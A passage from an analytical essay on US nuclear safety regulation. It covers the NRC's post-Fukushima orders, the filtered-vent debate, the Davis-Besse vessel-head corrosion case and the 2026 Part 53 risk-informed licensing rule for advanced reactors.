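| EA-12-050 | Reliable vents strong enough to withstand the pressure, for boiling-water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments | Adequate protection |
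| EA-12-051 | Instruments that reliably show the water level in the used-fuel pool | Exemption from the backfit rule |

The first order requires a three-phase plan that works for all the reactors on a site at once. The crew begins with the equipment installed in the plant, then connects portable pumps and generators kept on site, and finally receives more equipment from elsewhere. The industry calls this FLEX. Operators generally keep one more set of the main portable equipment than the site has reactors, and the industry set up shared depots near Memphis and Phoenix.

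The 2012 order requires an operator to assume that the power is gone and show how the crew would keep the fuel cool. Unlike the 1988 blackout rule, it sets no limit on how long the blackout may last. The operator also does not have to estimate how often the disaster would occur or explain what would cause it. This makes the order more deterministic than the blackout rule, even though the accident it covers is probably rarer.

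Portable equipment also helps when a single event disables all the installed backups. A flood that reaches the diesel room may disable every diesel generator in it, but crews can bring in a generator stored on higher ground and connect it at one of several points. However, they must move and connect the equipment after a disaster, when debris may block the roads. The NRC usually prefers installed equipment to human action, but here the human actions supplement the installed equipment rather than replace it.

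Because the Commission based the first two orders on adequate protection, it did not have to estimate how often an American plant might suffer a flood like the one at Fukushima. That estimate would have been very difficult to make. But this justification has no obvious limit. If any new insight can change what counts as adequate, the Commission can avoid the cost test whenever three of its members agree.

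The Commission did not extend the concept to the fuel-pool instruments. At Fukushima, uncertainty about the pools had drawn attention away from the damaged reactors, so better instruments were clearly useful. But their effect on calculated risk was hard to show, because instruments do not themselves cool the fuel. The Commission therefore exempted the order from the backfit rule.

In May 2014, however, the Commission closed a more expensive fuel-pool proposal, which would have made operators move used fuel into dry casks sooner, according to Bavol (2014), *Staff Evaluation and Recommendation for Japan Lessons-Learned Tier 3 Issue*. It also asked the staff to explain why arranging the fuel in the pool with eight cooler assemblies around each hot one would not substantially improve safety.

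### The 2019 rule and the new hazard estimates

The NRC planned to turn the orders into permanent regulations. It combined several rulemakings and expected this to produce a more coherent set of requirements for beyond-design-basis accidents (NRC, 2014). The Commission approved the resulting rule, 10 CFR 50.155, *Mitigation of beyond-design-basis events*, by three votes to two in January 2019.

The rule made the requirements for portable equipment and fuel-pool instruments permanent. It also incorporated the earlier requirement to prepare for large fires and explosions. The commissioners disagreed about floods and earthquakes.

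Miller and colleagues had found that American plants used inconsistent assumptions about floods, sometimes even for two reactors on the same site. Some plants relied too heavily on sandbags and temporary walls. Many of the estimates predated modern weather radar and current knowledge of earthquakes. In 2012 the NRC therefore told operators to re-estimate their hazards using current methods. The draft rule published in 2015 would have required the portable equipment to remain usable in the newly estimated flood or earthquake if this was worse than the one in the plant's design basis.

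The majority, Svinicki, Annie Caputo and David Wright, removed this requirement. The final rule requires reasonable protection of the equipment only against hazards as severe as those assumed in the plant's original design. The majority thought the NRC should decide plant by plant, under the backfit rule, whether the new hazard estimates justified further requirements. Jeff Baran and Stephen Burns dissented. Baran argued that it made no sense to base the protection of equipment meant for extreme disasters on outdated estimates of those disasters.

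A hypothetical plant was designed for a flood of 20 feet, and the new estimate is 24 feet. The operator stores its portable generators at 22 feet. The plant complies with the rule, but a 24-foot flood would submerge both the emergency diesels and the generators meant to replace them. The task force had warned of such a "cliff-edge" effect, in which a slightly higher flood does far more damage.

The majority's approach was less careless than this example may suggest. By 2019 many operators had checked their portable equipment against the new estimates and changed their plans where necessary. A site-by-site review can also account for how long a flood would last and how much warning the crew would have. But an operator's voluntary improvements are easier to reverse than a requirement, and the backfit rule again requires an estimate of the benefit of protecting against a very rare flood. The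 dissenters had the better argument, because the portable equipment is supposed to work when the assumptions behind the original design have proved wrong.

### Filtered vents

The two methods conflicted most clearly over containment vents. Mark I and Mark II containments are fairly small, so steam and hydrogen from an overheating core can quickly raise the pressure inside. Operators can open a vent before the containment fails, but if the fuel is already damaged, the escaping gas carries radioactive material. At Fukushima's Unit 1, the fuel was damaged within hours of the tsunami, and operators vented the containment about 23 hours after the tsunami struck. A filter on the vent line would trap much of the radioactive material. Several European countries had required such filters after Chernobyl.

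In November 2012 the NRC staff recommended filters for the 31 American reactors with these containments, at roughly $15 million each, or about $465 million in total. The staff acknowledged that the benefits they could express in money were less than the cost. They argued that filters were still justified once the Commission considered defense in depth and other factors they could not quantify.

A simplified calculation that ignores discounting shows why the quantified case was weak. If a reactor has a core damage frequency of 2 in 100,000 per year and 25 years left to run, the chance of a core melt in that time is about 1 in 2,000. A $15 million filter would pay for itself only if it prevented $30 billion of damage in each core melt. If the frequency were instead 2.6 in 10,000, the estimate that Apostolakis derived from American operating experience, the filter would have to prevent only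 about $2.3 billion. The result therefore depends heavily on a frequency that nobody knows well and on the value the analyst assigns to evacuated land.

The staff saw this uncertainty as a reason to strengthen the containment. These containments are more likely than larger ones to fail once a core has melted, so the plants rely heavily on preventing a melt. A filter would reduce the release regardless of what caused the accident. It would also make it easier for a crew to vent early, because they would no longer have to choose between a large release now and a possible rupture later.

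The industry replied that a filter cleans only the gas that passes through it. In a Mark I containment, molten fuel can spread across the floor and melt through the steel wall, letting the release bypass the filter. Water on the floor can prevent this and also traps some of the radioactive material. The Electric Power Research Institute concluded that, in many accidents, adding water and controlling the vents carefully could reduce releases about as well as a filter. The industry also feared that the cost-benefit test would no longer restrain the agency if defense in depth could outweigh an unfavorable result.

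In March 2013 the Commission required vents that would keep working during a core melt, and in June it replaced the 2012 vent order with a stricter one, EA-13-109. It did not require filters, but told the staff to prepare a rule on filtering and to consider other ways of limiting a release as part of that work.

By 2015 a much more detailed staff analysis had made the case for filters look weaker. The calculated cancer risk to people near the plants was already far below the safety goal, so no filter could reduce it by much. Suppose again that the core melts twice in 100,000 reactor-years, and that each melt gives the average person within ten miles a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. The annual risk is then 2 in 100 million, one hundredth of the objective of 2 in a million. Even a filter that stopped the entire release could lower the risk by only 2 in 100 million. In August 2015 the Commission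 ended the rulemaking and left the 2013 order in force. Under the order's second phase, operators planned to add water to the containment during a core melt.

The health objectives are a poor measure of what a filter does. Evacuation keeps many people from receiving large doses, so a release can have a small effect on cancer risk and still make a wide area uninhabitable. In her 2014 vote, Macfarlane urged the agency to look beyond radiation doses to the financial, ecological and social damage. The task force had concluded that the NRC did not need a separate rule on contaminated land because strong prevention and mitigation would stop radioactive material from escaping. That reasoning makes strong mitigation more important, and a filter would have been part of it.

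The best argument against the filters came from comparing them with adding water. If the containment wall melts without water, a filter alone achieves little, however often cores melt. The small calculated benefit was a weaker reason to reject the filters, because it depended on core damage estimates, and the filters were meant to protect against errors in those estimates.

In 2013 Satorius said the NRC needed consistent criteria on defense in depth for decisions such as whether to require filtered vents. The Commission made that decision without such criteria, and seven months later it declined to write any.

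## Davis-Besse and the charge that risk-informed regulation is deregulation

In the dispute over filtered vents, a low calculated risk counted against a new safeguard. Critics say risk estimates usually count against safeguards, and that "risk-informed" regulation is in practice deregulation. Their best-known case is Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio. In the winter of 2001–2002, the NRC let it run seven weeks past an inspection deadline while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor vessel.

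### The warning about cracked nozzles

The lid, or vessel head, of a pressurized-water reactor is part of the barrier that keeps the cooling water in. At Davis-Besse it was a steel cap 18 feet across and about six inches thick. Sixty-nine vertical tubes called nozzles passed through it, most of them for the control rods. A crack along the length of a nozzle lets water seep out, but a crack around its circumference is more dangerous because the pressure inside the vessel can eject the nozzle and leave a hole in the head.

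In spring 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large circumferential cracks in nozzles. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), 12 American reactors already had cracked nozzles or closely resembled Oconee. In August the NRC asked their operators to inspect the nozzles by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until the plant's refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

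The evidence against waiting was strong. All six other reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles, and three had circumferential cracks. A FirstEnergy manager agreed that Davis-Besse probably had leaks too. *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, a July 2002 critique published by the Nuclear Information and Resource Service, adds that the company's inspection in 2000 had missed 24 nozzles because they were hidden by deposits of boric acid, which is in the cooling water to help control the chain reaction.

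A fixed requirement already covered the problem. The plant's license prohibited any leak through the pressure boundary, which includes the vessel head and nozzles, and required a shutdown within 36 hours if the operator found one. But NRC officials thought they needed proof of a leak to enforce this requirement, and nobody could get that proof without shutting the reactor down. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected that an agency with this standard would probably never order a shutdown. NRC staff drafted a shutdown order on the ground that a potentially hazardous condition might exist. Until then, the NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once, in 1987, after finding control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom.

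### The decision to wait

GAO found that the NRC had no specific guidance for such a decision. The staff used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which they had written for changes to a plant's license. In mid-September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first of the guide's five principles, compliance with the regulations.

In late November the NRC told FirstEnergy that the draft order had gone to the Commissioners and asked whether the company could do anything to make the order unnecessary. The next day FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16, run the reactor 7 °F cooler, postpone maintenance on the emergency pumps, and assign an operator to switch the emergency cooling to a new water source after an accident. The NRC accepted within days.

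Apart from the earlier date, these measures probably achieved little. FirstEnergy said the lower temperature would reduce the chance of core damage from a cracked nozzle by 16 percent. An NRC specialist calculated, in an e-mail quoted in *Anatomy of a Flawed Decision*, that the lower temperature would reduce a crack's growth over two months by less than two degrees of the nozzle's 360-degree circumference. The "dedicated" operator also had other duties.

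The NRC gave two very different accounts of the five principles. The first is from a staff briefing on the day FirstEnergy confirmed its offer, which the critique reproduces. The second is from the agency's written evaluation a year later, which the NRC summarized in a letter to GAO (NRC 2004).

| Principle | Staff briefing, November 2001 | NRC evaluation, December 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with regulations | Probably not met, if someone inspected that day | Met, because past inspections followed the engineering code |
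| Defense in depth | One of three barriers probably degraded, though the containment was large | Met, because all three barriers were intact and reliable |
| Safety margins | Probably reduced | Met, because even the largest cracks found at other plants left considerable margin |
| Small increase in risk | Between 1.1 in a million and 1.3 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Met |
| Monitoring | None until the inspection | Not relevant to a decision covering about six weeks |

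GAO found no record of how the staff got from the first assessment to the second. When the NRC wrote that all three barriers had been intact, it had known for nine months that one had nearly failed. The later account can be defended only as a reconstruction of what the staff believed in 2001, and the briefing shows that they had doubts.

### What the risk estimate covered

The NRC estimated that a cracked nozzle would break off and cause a loss of coolant about once in 50 years. FirstEnergy supplied the probability that such an accident would damage the core, about 1 in 370.

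Increase in CDF = 0.02 × 0.0027 = 5.4 in 100,000 per year

This is more than five times the largest increase that Regulatory Guide 1.174 normally allows, and GAO concluded that the NRC had exceeded its own guideline. The NRC replied that the figure was only an intermediate step. The plant would run for seven more weeks, or 0.13 of a year, so the increase averaged over the year was about 5 in a million, which is within the guideline. (Multiplying the two figures actually gives about 7 in a million.)

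The NRC was right about the period, because the staff were deciding only whether to allow the extra weeks. But the averaged figure looks more certain than it was. Averaging the top of the staff's November range in the same way gives an increase of about 1.7 in 100,000, which is again above the guideline. The staff had written in November 2001 that the risk could be "above the normally accepted guidelines". GAO's consultants, three professors of nuclear engineering, thought a proper uncertainty analysis would have shown that the estimate was of questionable value.

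Officials also disagreed about how much the estimate had mattered. Some told GAO they had relied on it, and one had ignored it. Another had wanted to issue the order because he thought the data on cracking were too poor to show that the risk was low enough.

Davis-Besse shut down on February 16, and the inspection found three cracked nozzles, about as many as the staff had predicted. In early March, after removing about 900 pounds of boric acid from the vessel head, workers found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid had eaten through the full thickness of the carbon steel, leaving only the stainless steel lining, which was three-sixteenths of an inch thick and not designed to hold pressure. The lining had bulged and begun to crack.

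The NRC's risk estimate did not include corrosion of the vessel head. According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the agency had considered this possibility in 1993 and judged it unlikely because they expected someone to detect a leaking nozzle before the acid did much damage.

FirstEnergy's figure of 1 in 370 was also doubtful because it depended on the emergency cooling. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, NRC inspectors preliminarily found in 2003 that this equipment had serious defects and might not have worked properly. If it had a one in ten chance of failing, the estimated risk from a broken nozzle would have been 37 times higher. The NRC later analyzed the faults together and estimated a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over the year before the shutdown.

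In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the vessel head could have held for another 2 to 13 months after February 16, 2002. FirstEnergy's original shutdown date, six weeks after February 16, would have left little margin at the low end of that range.

### Why inspectors missed the corrosion

The corrosion also went undetected under the fixed rules. The NRC allowed leakage of up to one gallon a minute from unidentified sources, but FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute. The rules for inspecting the vessel head did not require operators to remove the insulation that hid some of the nozzles.

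There were other signs. Between late 1998 and May 2001, workers had to clean boric acid from the containment's air coolers 28 times, and filters on the radiation monitors clogged hundreds of times. Some of the filters contained rust. The resident inspectors knew of these problems but did not realize they could mean that the vessel head was corroding.

The NRC's risk-informed oversight made the connection harder for anyone else to see. Under the system it introduced in 2000, inspectors could report only findings of more than minor significance, so the leaks disappeared from their reports. The NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' programs against boric acid corrosion, which inspectors had seldom used because other work had higher priority. Until the discovery, Davis-Besse received only green ratings, the best available. But the NRC had also considered FirstEnergy a good performer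 under the previous system, so the new system was not the only cause.

### The two investigations and the NRC's reply

On December 30, 2002, the NRC's Inspector General, who investigates the agency independently, reported that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had "in large part" driven the delay. He also found that the staff had informally set an unreasonably high standard of proof, had not fully understood the company's compensating measures, and had failed to document the reasons for their decision.

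The five Commissioners replied in a letter that the NRC released in January 2003. They called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" and partly accepted only the criticism of the documentation and the compensating measures. They said the staff had considered the cost to FirstEnergy only after agreeing unanimously that the delay raised no significant safety concern. They added that the staff's predictions about the cracks had proved correct and that nobody making the decision had known about the corrosion. They also said the December date had never been a fixed deadline, since the NRC had invited operators to justify a later one.

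In 2004 GAO concluded that the process behind the decision lacked credibility, but that the records were too poor to show whether the decision itself was reasonable. GAO found nothing in the records to support or refute the Inspector General's finding about money. It recommended that the NRC write guidance on when to shut a plant down, including how to weigh risk estimates against other considerations, and that it look for early signs of declining safety in how operators run their plants. The NRC rejected both recommendations. It said its existing guidance was sufficient in the vast majority of cases, and that judging an operator's safety culture was subjective and came too close to managing the plant.

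The NRC's best argument was that a shutdown on December 31 would have revealed the same cavity, so the extension did not cause the corrosion. But the extension exposed the public to seven more weeks of a risk that the staff had not calculated. The staff's accurate prediction about the cracks supports the decision less, because it shows only that they were right about the accident they had modeled.

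The agency also said that any risk assessment assumes complete and accurate information from the operator, and that FirstEnergy's information had been inconsistent with the facts. The NRC later fined the company more than $5 million, the largest fine in its history, and FirstEnergy paid another $28 million under a settlement. The inaccurate information explains part of the failure, but it also shows how much a risk estimate depends on a company with a financial interest in the result. After the discovery, the NRC required more extensive examinations of vessel heads throughout the industry, regardless of operators' own risk estimates.

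### The deregulation charge

David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, had criticized the NRC's use of PRA before anyone found the cavity. In *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* (2000), he objected that operators' PRAs assumed reactor vessels could not fail, and that the NRC had set no minimum standard for these studies. He and Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the same organization, became prominent critics of how the agency used risk estimates.

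Their charge is mainly about who decides when to use PRA. An operator can ask for relief if its PRA shows that a requirement adds little safety, but it does not have to propose a new requirement if its PRA reveals a gap in the rules. To impose one, the NRC must normally satisfy the backfit rule. The 1995 policy statement, which the NRC reprints in Regulatory Guide 1.174, covers both cases in one paragraph.

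The numerical guidelines have a similar effect. Suppose the NRC approves a change that raises a plant's core damage frequency by 9 in a million. If the agency later wanted to reverse the change, the resulting reduction of 9 in a million would usually be too small to justify a new requirement. Relaxations can therefore accumulate that the agency would struggle to reverse one at a time.

The critics also complain that the NRC relied on PRAs for years without regulating their quality. It endorsed a technical standard only in the 2000s, and in 2014 it declined to require operators of existing plants to keep their PRAs up to date. Scholars such as Downer and Ramana add that nobody can confirm the calculated frequencies from experience, so a regulator that accepts them has no independent check.

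Some industry specialists accept part of this account. Kee and Johnson (2016), in *Review of PRA in Regulated Power Reactor Applications*, see a tension between using PRA to relax excessive requirements and using it to strengthen safety. They estimate that maintaining a PRA for a two-reactor site costs about $1 million a year. They believe that complying with the regulations already ensures very low risk, so they think owners have little reason to spend more on PRA than the law requires unless it saves them money elsewhere. If so, operators will tend to use voluntary PRA where it offers relief from requirements, as the critics expect.

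### The defense

Defenders of PRA reply that it exposed weaknesses in plants that complied with every rule. Risk studies drew attention to small leaks, station blackout and accidents that bypass the containment, and the NRC based new requirements on some of these findings. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, traces this history in *Safe Enough?* (2021). Since the 1970s, PRA has led to new requirements as well as relief from existing ones.

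The NRC also points out that relief must pass tests other than the risk calculation. In its reply to GAO, it called the combination of deterministic and probabilistic factors a strength of its decisions. But an operator that uses PRA only to look for relief breaks no rule.

The defense of risk-informed inspection is more persuasive. The staff of a typical plant write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, and inspectors can follow up only some of them, so they need a way to set priorities. Without PRA they would rely on experience and habit, and at Davis-Besse experienced inspectors saw the signs of corrosion and thought them unimportant. With PRA they at least have to state why one system matters more than another, although they will still neglect a danger that the model leaves out.

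### Counting requirements added and removed

Whether changes based on PRA have mostly relaxed requirements, as the charge of deregulation implies, depends on the period. During the 1980s, the NRC used risk findings mainly to add requirements, including the rules on failed reactor shutdowns and station blackouts. After the 1995 policy statement, its main risk-informed programs allowed plants longer repair times, less strict quality rules and fewer hydrogen controls. The largest additions since then were the orders after Fukushima, and the NRC justified the main ones as necessary for adequate protection, without calculating how much they would reduce risk.

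Kee and Johnson list 13 risk-informed initiatives, 12 of which concern technical specifications, such as limits on repair times and intervals between tests. Nearly all of these 12 would give operators more flexibility. The other initiative is the fire program, which led some operators to install new equipment. The list supports the critics' view that risk-informed changes tend to loosen requirements, but Kee and Johnson record only six of the 13 as implemented.

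Operators also gained less from the relief than the word "deregulation" suggests. Kee and Johnson estimate that flexible test intervals save a site with two reactors up to $250,000 a year, if it can recover all the avoided labor costs. They also examined nine shutdowns that technical specifications had required since 2006 and found that the program for longer repair times could have avoided only two. The other seven involved leaks through the pressure boundary, the same type of fault as at Davis-Besse. The program does not cover the ban on such leaks, so operators must still shut down, whatever risk their PRA estimates.

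A count of rules is a crude measure because removing one backup generator could add more risk than relaxing the paperwork for a thousand valves. But the record since 1995 supports the narrower charge that operators and the NRC have used PRA more readily to relax requirements than to add them. That pattern alone doesn't show whether plants have become less safe as a result.

### Why safety trends do not settle the question

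Automatic scrams fell steeply after 1983, mostly before the main relief programs began. Defenders can cite this fall as part of a long improvement in performance, but it is little evidence about the programs' effect.

Estimates of core damage frequency are even harder to interpret, because they change when analysts revise their models. GAO gives a range of 4 to 6.6 in 100,000 per year for Davis-Besse, excluding the added risk from the nozzles. The difference of 2.6 in 100,000 is larger than any single increase that Regulatory Guide 1.174 normally allows. New data or methods alone could therefore account for a modest rise or fall in the fleet's average.

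Accident precursors are better evidence because they are real events in which a plant lost some of its protection against core damage. The NRC calls a precursor significant if the chance of core damage was at least 1 in 1,000. Davis-Besse was well above that threshold, and the agency identified no other significant precursor in the following two decades. The closest was in 2020, when a windstorm cut off grid power to the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. This record is evidence against the claim that the relief programs led to a rapid decline in safety.

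It cannot rule out a slower one, because such events are so rare. Suppose the fleet would normally have one significant precursor every five years, and relief doubled the rate. Over ten years, the expected number would rise from two to four, but there would still be about a one in four chance of seeing two or fewer, in which case nobody would notice a change. Core damage is rarer still. A fleet of 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 5 in 100,000 per year, would average one accident in 200 years.

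Comparing plants that adopted the relief programs with those that did not would help, but adoption was voluntary. Operators with better PRAs and more staff may have applied first, and their plants may have been safer to begin with. Much else changed over the same years, including maintenance practices, ownership and the equipment added after Fukushima. The most direct test would compare failure rates for the same types of equipment before and after relief, though this too would take years of data.

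Routine performance measures can also miss serious deterioration. Davis-Besse had green ratings for nearly two years while the cavity grew, so a study of those ratings in 2001 would have counted it as a plant where the new system was working well.

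## Part 53: a licensing route that puts risk assessment at the center

At existing plants, the NRC used PRA to adjust rules it had written for water-cooled reactors. Developers of reactors cooled by liquid sodium, helium or molten salt would rather not start from those rules. In March 2026 the NRC finished a separate set of rules, 10 CFR Part 53, under which the developer uses a risk assessment to help choose the accidents the plant must withstand and the equipment that matters most.

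### Why rules for water-cooled reactors fit other designs poorly

Many of the fixed requirements assume that the coolant is water under high pressure, which turns to steam and escapes if a pipe breaks. Sodium coolant stays liquid up to about 880 °C without being pressurized, so a broken pipe would not empty the reactor vessel in the same way. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and the rules on emergency cooling don't address these hazards. In some molten-salt reactors, the fuel is already liquid. In its replies to comments on Part 53, the NRC (2026) acknowledged that "core damage" may have no useful meaning for such designs, in which case core damage frequency can't be used to measure their risk.

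A developer can ask for exemptions from rules that do not fit its design. White notes that Kairos Power and Abilene Christian University obtained construction permits for test and research reactors with such exemptions. But NRC staff must judge each exemption separately, and GAO warned in 2015 that this would make licensing less certain for advanced reactors than for designs that need no exemptions.

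In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write an optional framework for any reactor technology by the end of 2027. The staff sent a draft to the Commission in March 2023. The Commission ordered changes a year later, and the NRC published the revised proposal and received 152 submissions on it. According to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the Commission affirmed the final rule on March 25, 2026, during a wider rewrite of its regulations under Executive Order 14300. Developers may still apply under Part 50, or under Part 52, which combines the construction and operating licenses.

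### How TerraPower's method selects events

Part 53 draws heavily on the Licensing Modernization Project, an industry effort supported by the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Energy Institute published the project's method in 2019, and the NRC endorsed it for reactors not cooled by water. TerraPower used it for its sodium-cooled plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, which the NRC licensed for construction under Part 50. As White explains, a developer that uses the method must still comply with the Part 50 rules or justify an exemption.

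The developer builds a PRA of the design and sorts the accident sequences by frequency. The example below is a simplified sodium-cooled plant with invented figures. The pumps that circulate the sodium stop once in 20 years, and the control rods shut the reactor down. Air coolers with fans normally remove the decay heat, but they fail one time in 50. Air rising naturally past the outside of the reactor vessel then removes the heat, but this backup fails one time in 1,000.

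| What happens after the pumps stop | Frequency per year | Category and its range |
|---|---|---|
| The air coolers work | 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049 | Anticipated operational occurrence (more than 1 in 100) |
| The air coolers fail, but the natural air flow works | 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001 | Design-basis event (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100) |
| Both fail | 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 1 in a million | Beyond-design-basis event (5 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000) |

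The developer then compares the radiation dose at the site boundary, measured in rem, with a target that depends on the sequence's frequency. For design-basis events, the target rises from 1 rem at a frequency of 1 in 100 to 25 rem at 1 in 10,000. The scale is logarithmic, so the target for the second sequence is 5 rem.

Next, the developer decides which equipment to classify as safety-related. Suppose it chooses the natural air flow and not the air coolers. The developer then turns the design-basis event into a design-basis accident by assuming that only safety-related equipment works, and uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the dose stays within 25 rem.

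This last step limits the harm from an error in the PRA. If the air coolers actually failed one time in four, the second sequence would happen more than once in 100 years and belong in the first category, with a stricter target. The design-basis accident would not change, because it already assumes that the coolers are unavailable. But if the analysts overlook an accident, such as a sodium fire that blocks the air flow, no design-basis accident will be derived from it. Under the older approach, the largest pipe break stayed on the regulator's list no matter how rare anyone thought it was.

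### What Part 53 fixes and what it leaves to the developer

Part 53 uses similar categories but gives no frequencies for them. The eCFR's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) defines an anticipated sequence as one expected at least once in the plant's life. Unlikely sequences are "infrequent rather than rare", and very unlikely ones are rare. The developer proposes the boundaries between categories and the criteria for judging whether the plant's response is acceptable. The developer must also consider combinations of equipment failure, human error and outside hazards, and account for interactions between reactors if the plant has more than one.

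| Subject | What the rule fixes | What the developer proposes |
|---|---|---|
| Design-basis accidents | At least one, analyzed deterministically with only safety-related equipment | Which accidents |
| Dose in those accidents | At most 25 rem in any two hours at the edge of the area the operator controls, and 25 rem during the whole release at the edge of the surrounding low-population zone | The design that achieves it |
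| Other events | A risk measure and an objective acceptable to the NRC | The measure and the objective |
| Equipment | Three classes; full quality assurance for safety-related equipment | Which equipment belongs in each class, and any extra requirements for the middle class |
| Defense in depth | No exclusive reliance on a single feature, human action or program | The layers |

The middle class is equipment that is not safety-related but still matters for risk or defense in depth. The air coolers in the example would probably belong there. They might need special testing, but not necessarily the full quality assurance that safety-related equipment must have.

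The 25 rem figure comes from the older rules. One commenter pointed out that the Environmental Protection Agency recommends sheltering or evacuating people when they would otherwise receive 1 to 5 rem over four days, and asked how the NRC could accept 25. The NRC replied that the figure is a reference value for designing equipment, not an acceptable dose. That answer is reasonable if the other criteria keep the actual risk low, but the developer proposes many of those criteria itself.

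The defense-in-depth requirement is looser than the single-failure criterion, because it allows a single failure to disable a whole system if the plant has some other means of dealing with the range of events. The Nuclear Energy Institute wanted the NRC to delete the requirement or at least make it depend on the uncertainty in the analysis. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted to extend it to design-basis accidents. The NRC refused both requests but added the word "exclusively" to the final text. It said that without specific requirements, the new flexibility could allow a plant that prevented accidents but did nothing to mitigate them.

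The developer must perform a PRA, another systematic risk evaluation, or a combination of the two, and update it at least every five years. The Commission had declined to impose this duty on existing reactors. According to K&L Gates, PRA largely complements the other requirements under Parts 50 and 52, but under Part 53 it is central to classifying equipment and to planning for emergencies and security.

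### Whether the health objectives should become law

The longest dispute was over the two quantitative health objectives from the 1986 safety goals, which cap a plant's added risk at 0.1 percent of the background risk. The NRC had never made meeting them a condition of a license, but the drafts of Part 53 that its staff wrote from 2020 on would have done so. According to White, all four Commissioners then in office rejected the idea in their votes.

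In March 2024 the Commission disapproved "codification of the quantitative health objectives", in the NRC's words, and told its staff to have applicants propose one or more risk metrics instead. Commissioner David Wright had suggested this. White reports that Wright's vote would have allowed applicants to use the health objectives, core damage frequency, large release frequency or a new measure they could justify. The final rule requires "comprehensive risk metrics" and "associated risk performance objectives", meaning measures of the plant's overall risk and the values those measures must meet.

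Opponents of codification relied partly on the NRC's own policy. Edits to the draft that the NRC published deleted the objectives because the Commission had said since 1990 that the safety goals were for generic questions, not individual plants. Compliance with a legal limit would also depend on uncertain PRA results. A plant just below the limit could fall out of compliance because analysts changed their model, even if nobody had changed the plant.

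The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Charts a Path Forward on Part 53* argued instead that nobody could comply with the requirement because the health effects are too small to measure. The institute advocates nuclear power, but it is right that the effects are small. If 50,000 people live within ten miles of a plant, about 100 of them die each year of cancers that the plant did not cause, and the cancer objective allows the plant to add 0.1 deaths a year. But a regulator could require the developer to calculate the risk without requiring anyone to measure it, as the final rule does. The NRC says that operators do not have to demonstrate continuously that they meet the objectives they proposed. Most metrics an applicant might propose would be just as hard to verify by observation.

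Supporters of a common standard had the better argument on comparability. The Union of Concerned Scientists told the NRC that the requirement for risk metrics was too subjective to ensure that new reactors would be comparable in safety to existing ones. Two developers could each propose a limit based on numbers that the NRC has long used, yet allow different levels of risk. Suppose a core melt gives the average person within ten miles a 1 in 1,000 chance of fatal cancer. A core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year would then limit that person's annual cancer risk to 1 in 10 million, while the health objective may allow 2 in 1 million, 20 times as much.

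The NRC replied that the rule was clear enough to ensure comparable safety, and that the metric was only one of many requirements. The other requirements narrow the difference between plants. But the NRC can compare two developers' risk estimates only by converting them to the same measure, and the rule does not require developers to make that conversion.

Either choice invites litigation. If the objectives were law, opponents of a plant could challenge every input to its PRA in a licensing hearing, from pump failure rates to evacuation speeds. When an applicant proposes its own metric, opponents can still challenge the calculation and can ask why the NRC accepted the metric. One commenter argued that a rule with no definition of "safe enough" was arbitrary and would hold similar applicants to different standards. The NRC answered that the law does not require it to define adequate protection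 as a number and that no single requirement decides whether a plant is safe enough.

Some developers also disliked being free to choose their own metrics, because the NRC's existing ones had taken years to develop and a single applicant could hardly do the same during a license review. The NRC named the health objectives as one acceptable choice and promised guidance on others, but denied that this would make the health objectives a requirement in practice. In *Part 53*, its assessment of the final rule, the Breakthrough Institute expects most applicants to choose established benchmarks anyway. That seems likely, since an applicant with a new metric has to persuade the NRC to accept both the metric and the plant.

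The Commission avoided writing a particular number into law but still made calculated risk part of the test for a license. A plant can now be denied a license because its calculated risk is too high, even if it meets every fixed dose limit. A low risk estimate still cannot excuse a plant that breaks a fixed requirement.

### Reactors without a conventional containment

Under Part 53, a plant's primary safety function is to limit the release of radioactive material. The developer does not have to use a containment building for this and may instead combine several barriers, such as the fuel, the coolant and the reactor vessel, into what the NRC calls a functional containment. TerraPower uses this approach at Kemmerer, and Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists has objected that the plant will lack a real containment.

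Developers reply that a building designed to hold high-pressure steam serves little purpose around a reactor that contains none. This is a good reason not to copy existing containment designs, but it does not address the structuralists' argument for an outer barrier, because barriers inside the reactor are more likely to fail together, for example if the core becomes much hotter than the designers expected.

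The rule gives limited protection against such errors. It requires defense in depth to compensate for uncertainty in the safety analysis, but the eCFR's *Analysis requirements* (2026) also requires developers to use their PRA or other risk evaluation to judge whether their defense in depth is adequate. Powers of the ACRS pointed out this circularity in 2000. The main fixed check is the ban on relying exclusively on one feature, but two layers that share a hidden weakness could still satisfy it.

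### Risk assessment with little operating experience

Analysts of water-cooled reactors can draw on thousands of reactor-years of data on pumps, valves and operators, but the developer of a new type of reactor has far less data. To show with 95 percent confidence that the natural air flow in the earlier example fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the developer would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a failure. In practice, the developer relies on smaller experiments and computer models, so an error in the models' physics could affect every estimate that uses them.

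The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), a group that promotes advanced reactors, asked the NRC to accept a wider range of risk assessment methods. The NRC did so in the final rule, which allows other systematic evaluations in place of a PRA. The Breakthrough Institute considers this important for designs that lack the data for a full PRA. The danger is that the least familiar reactors could be analyzed in less detail than any others.

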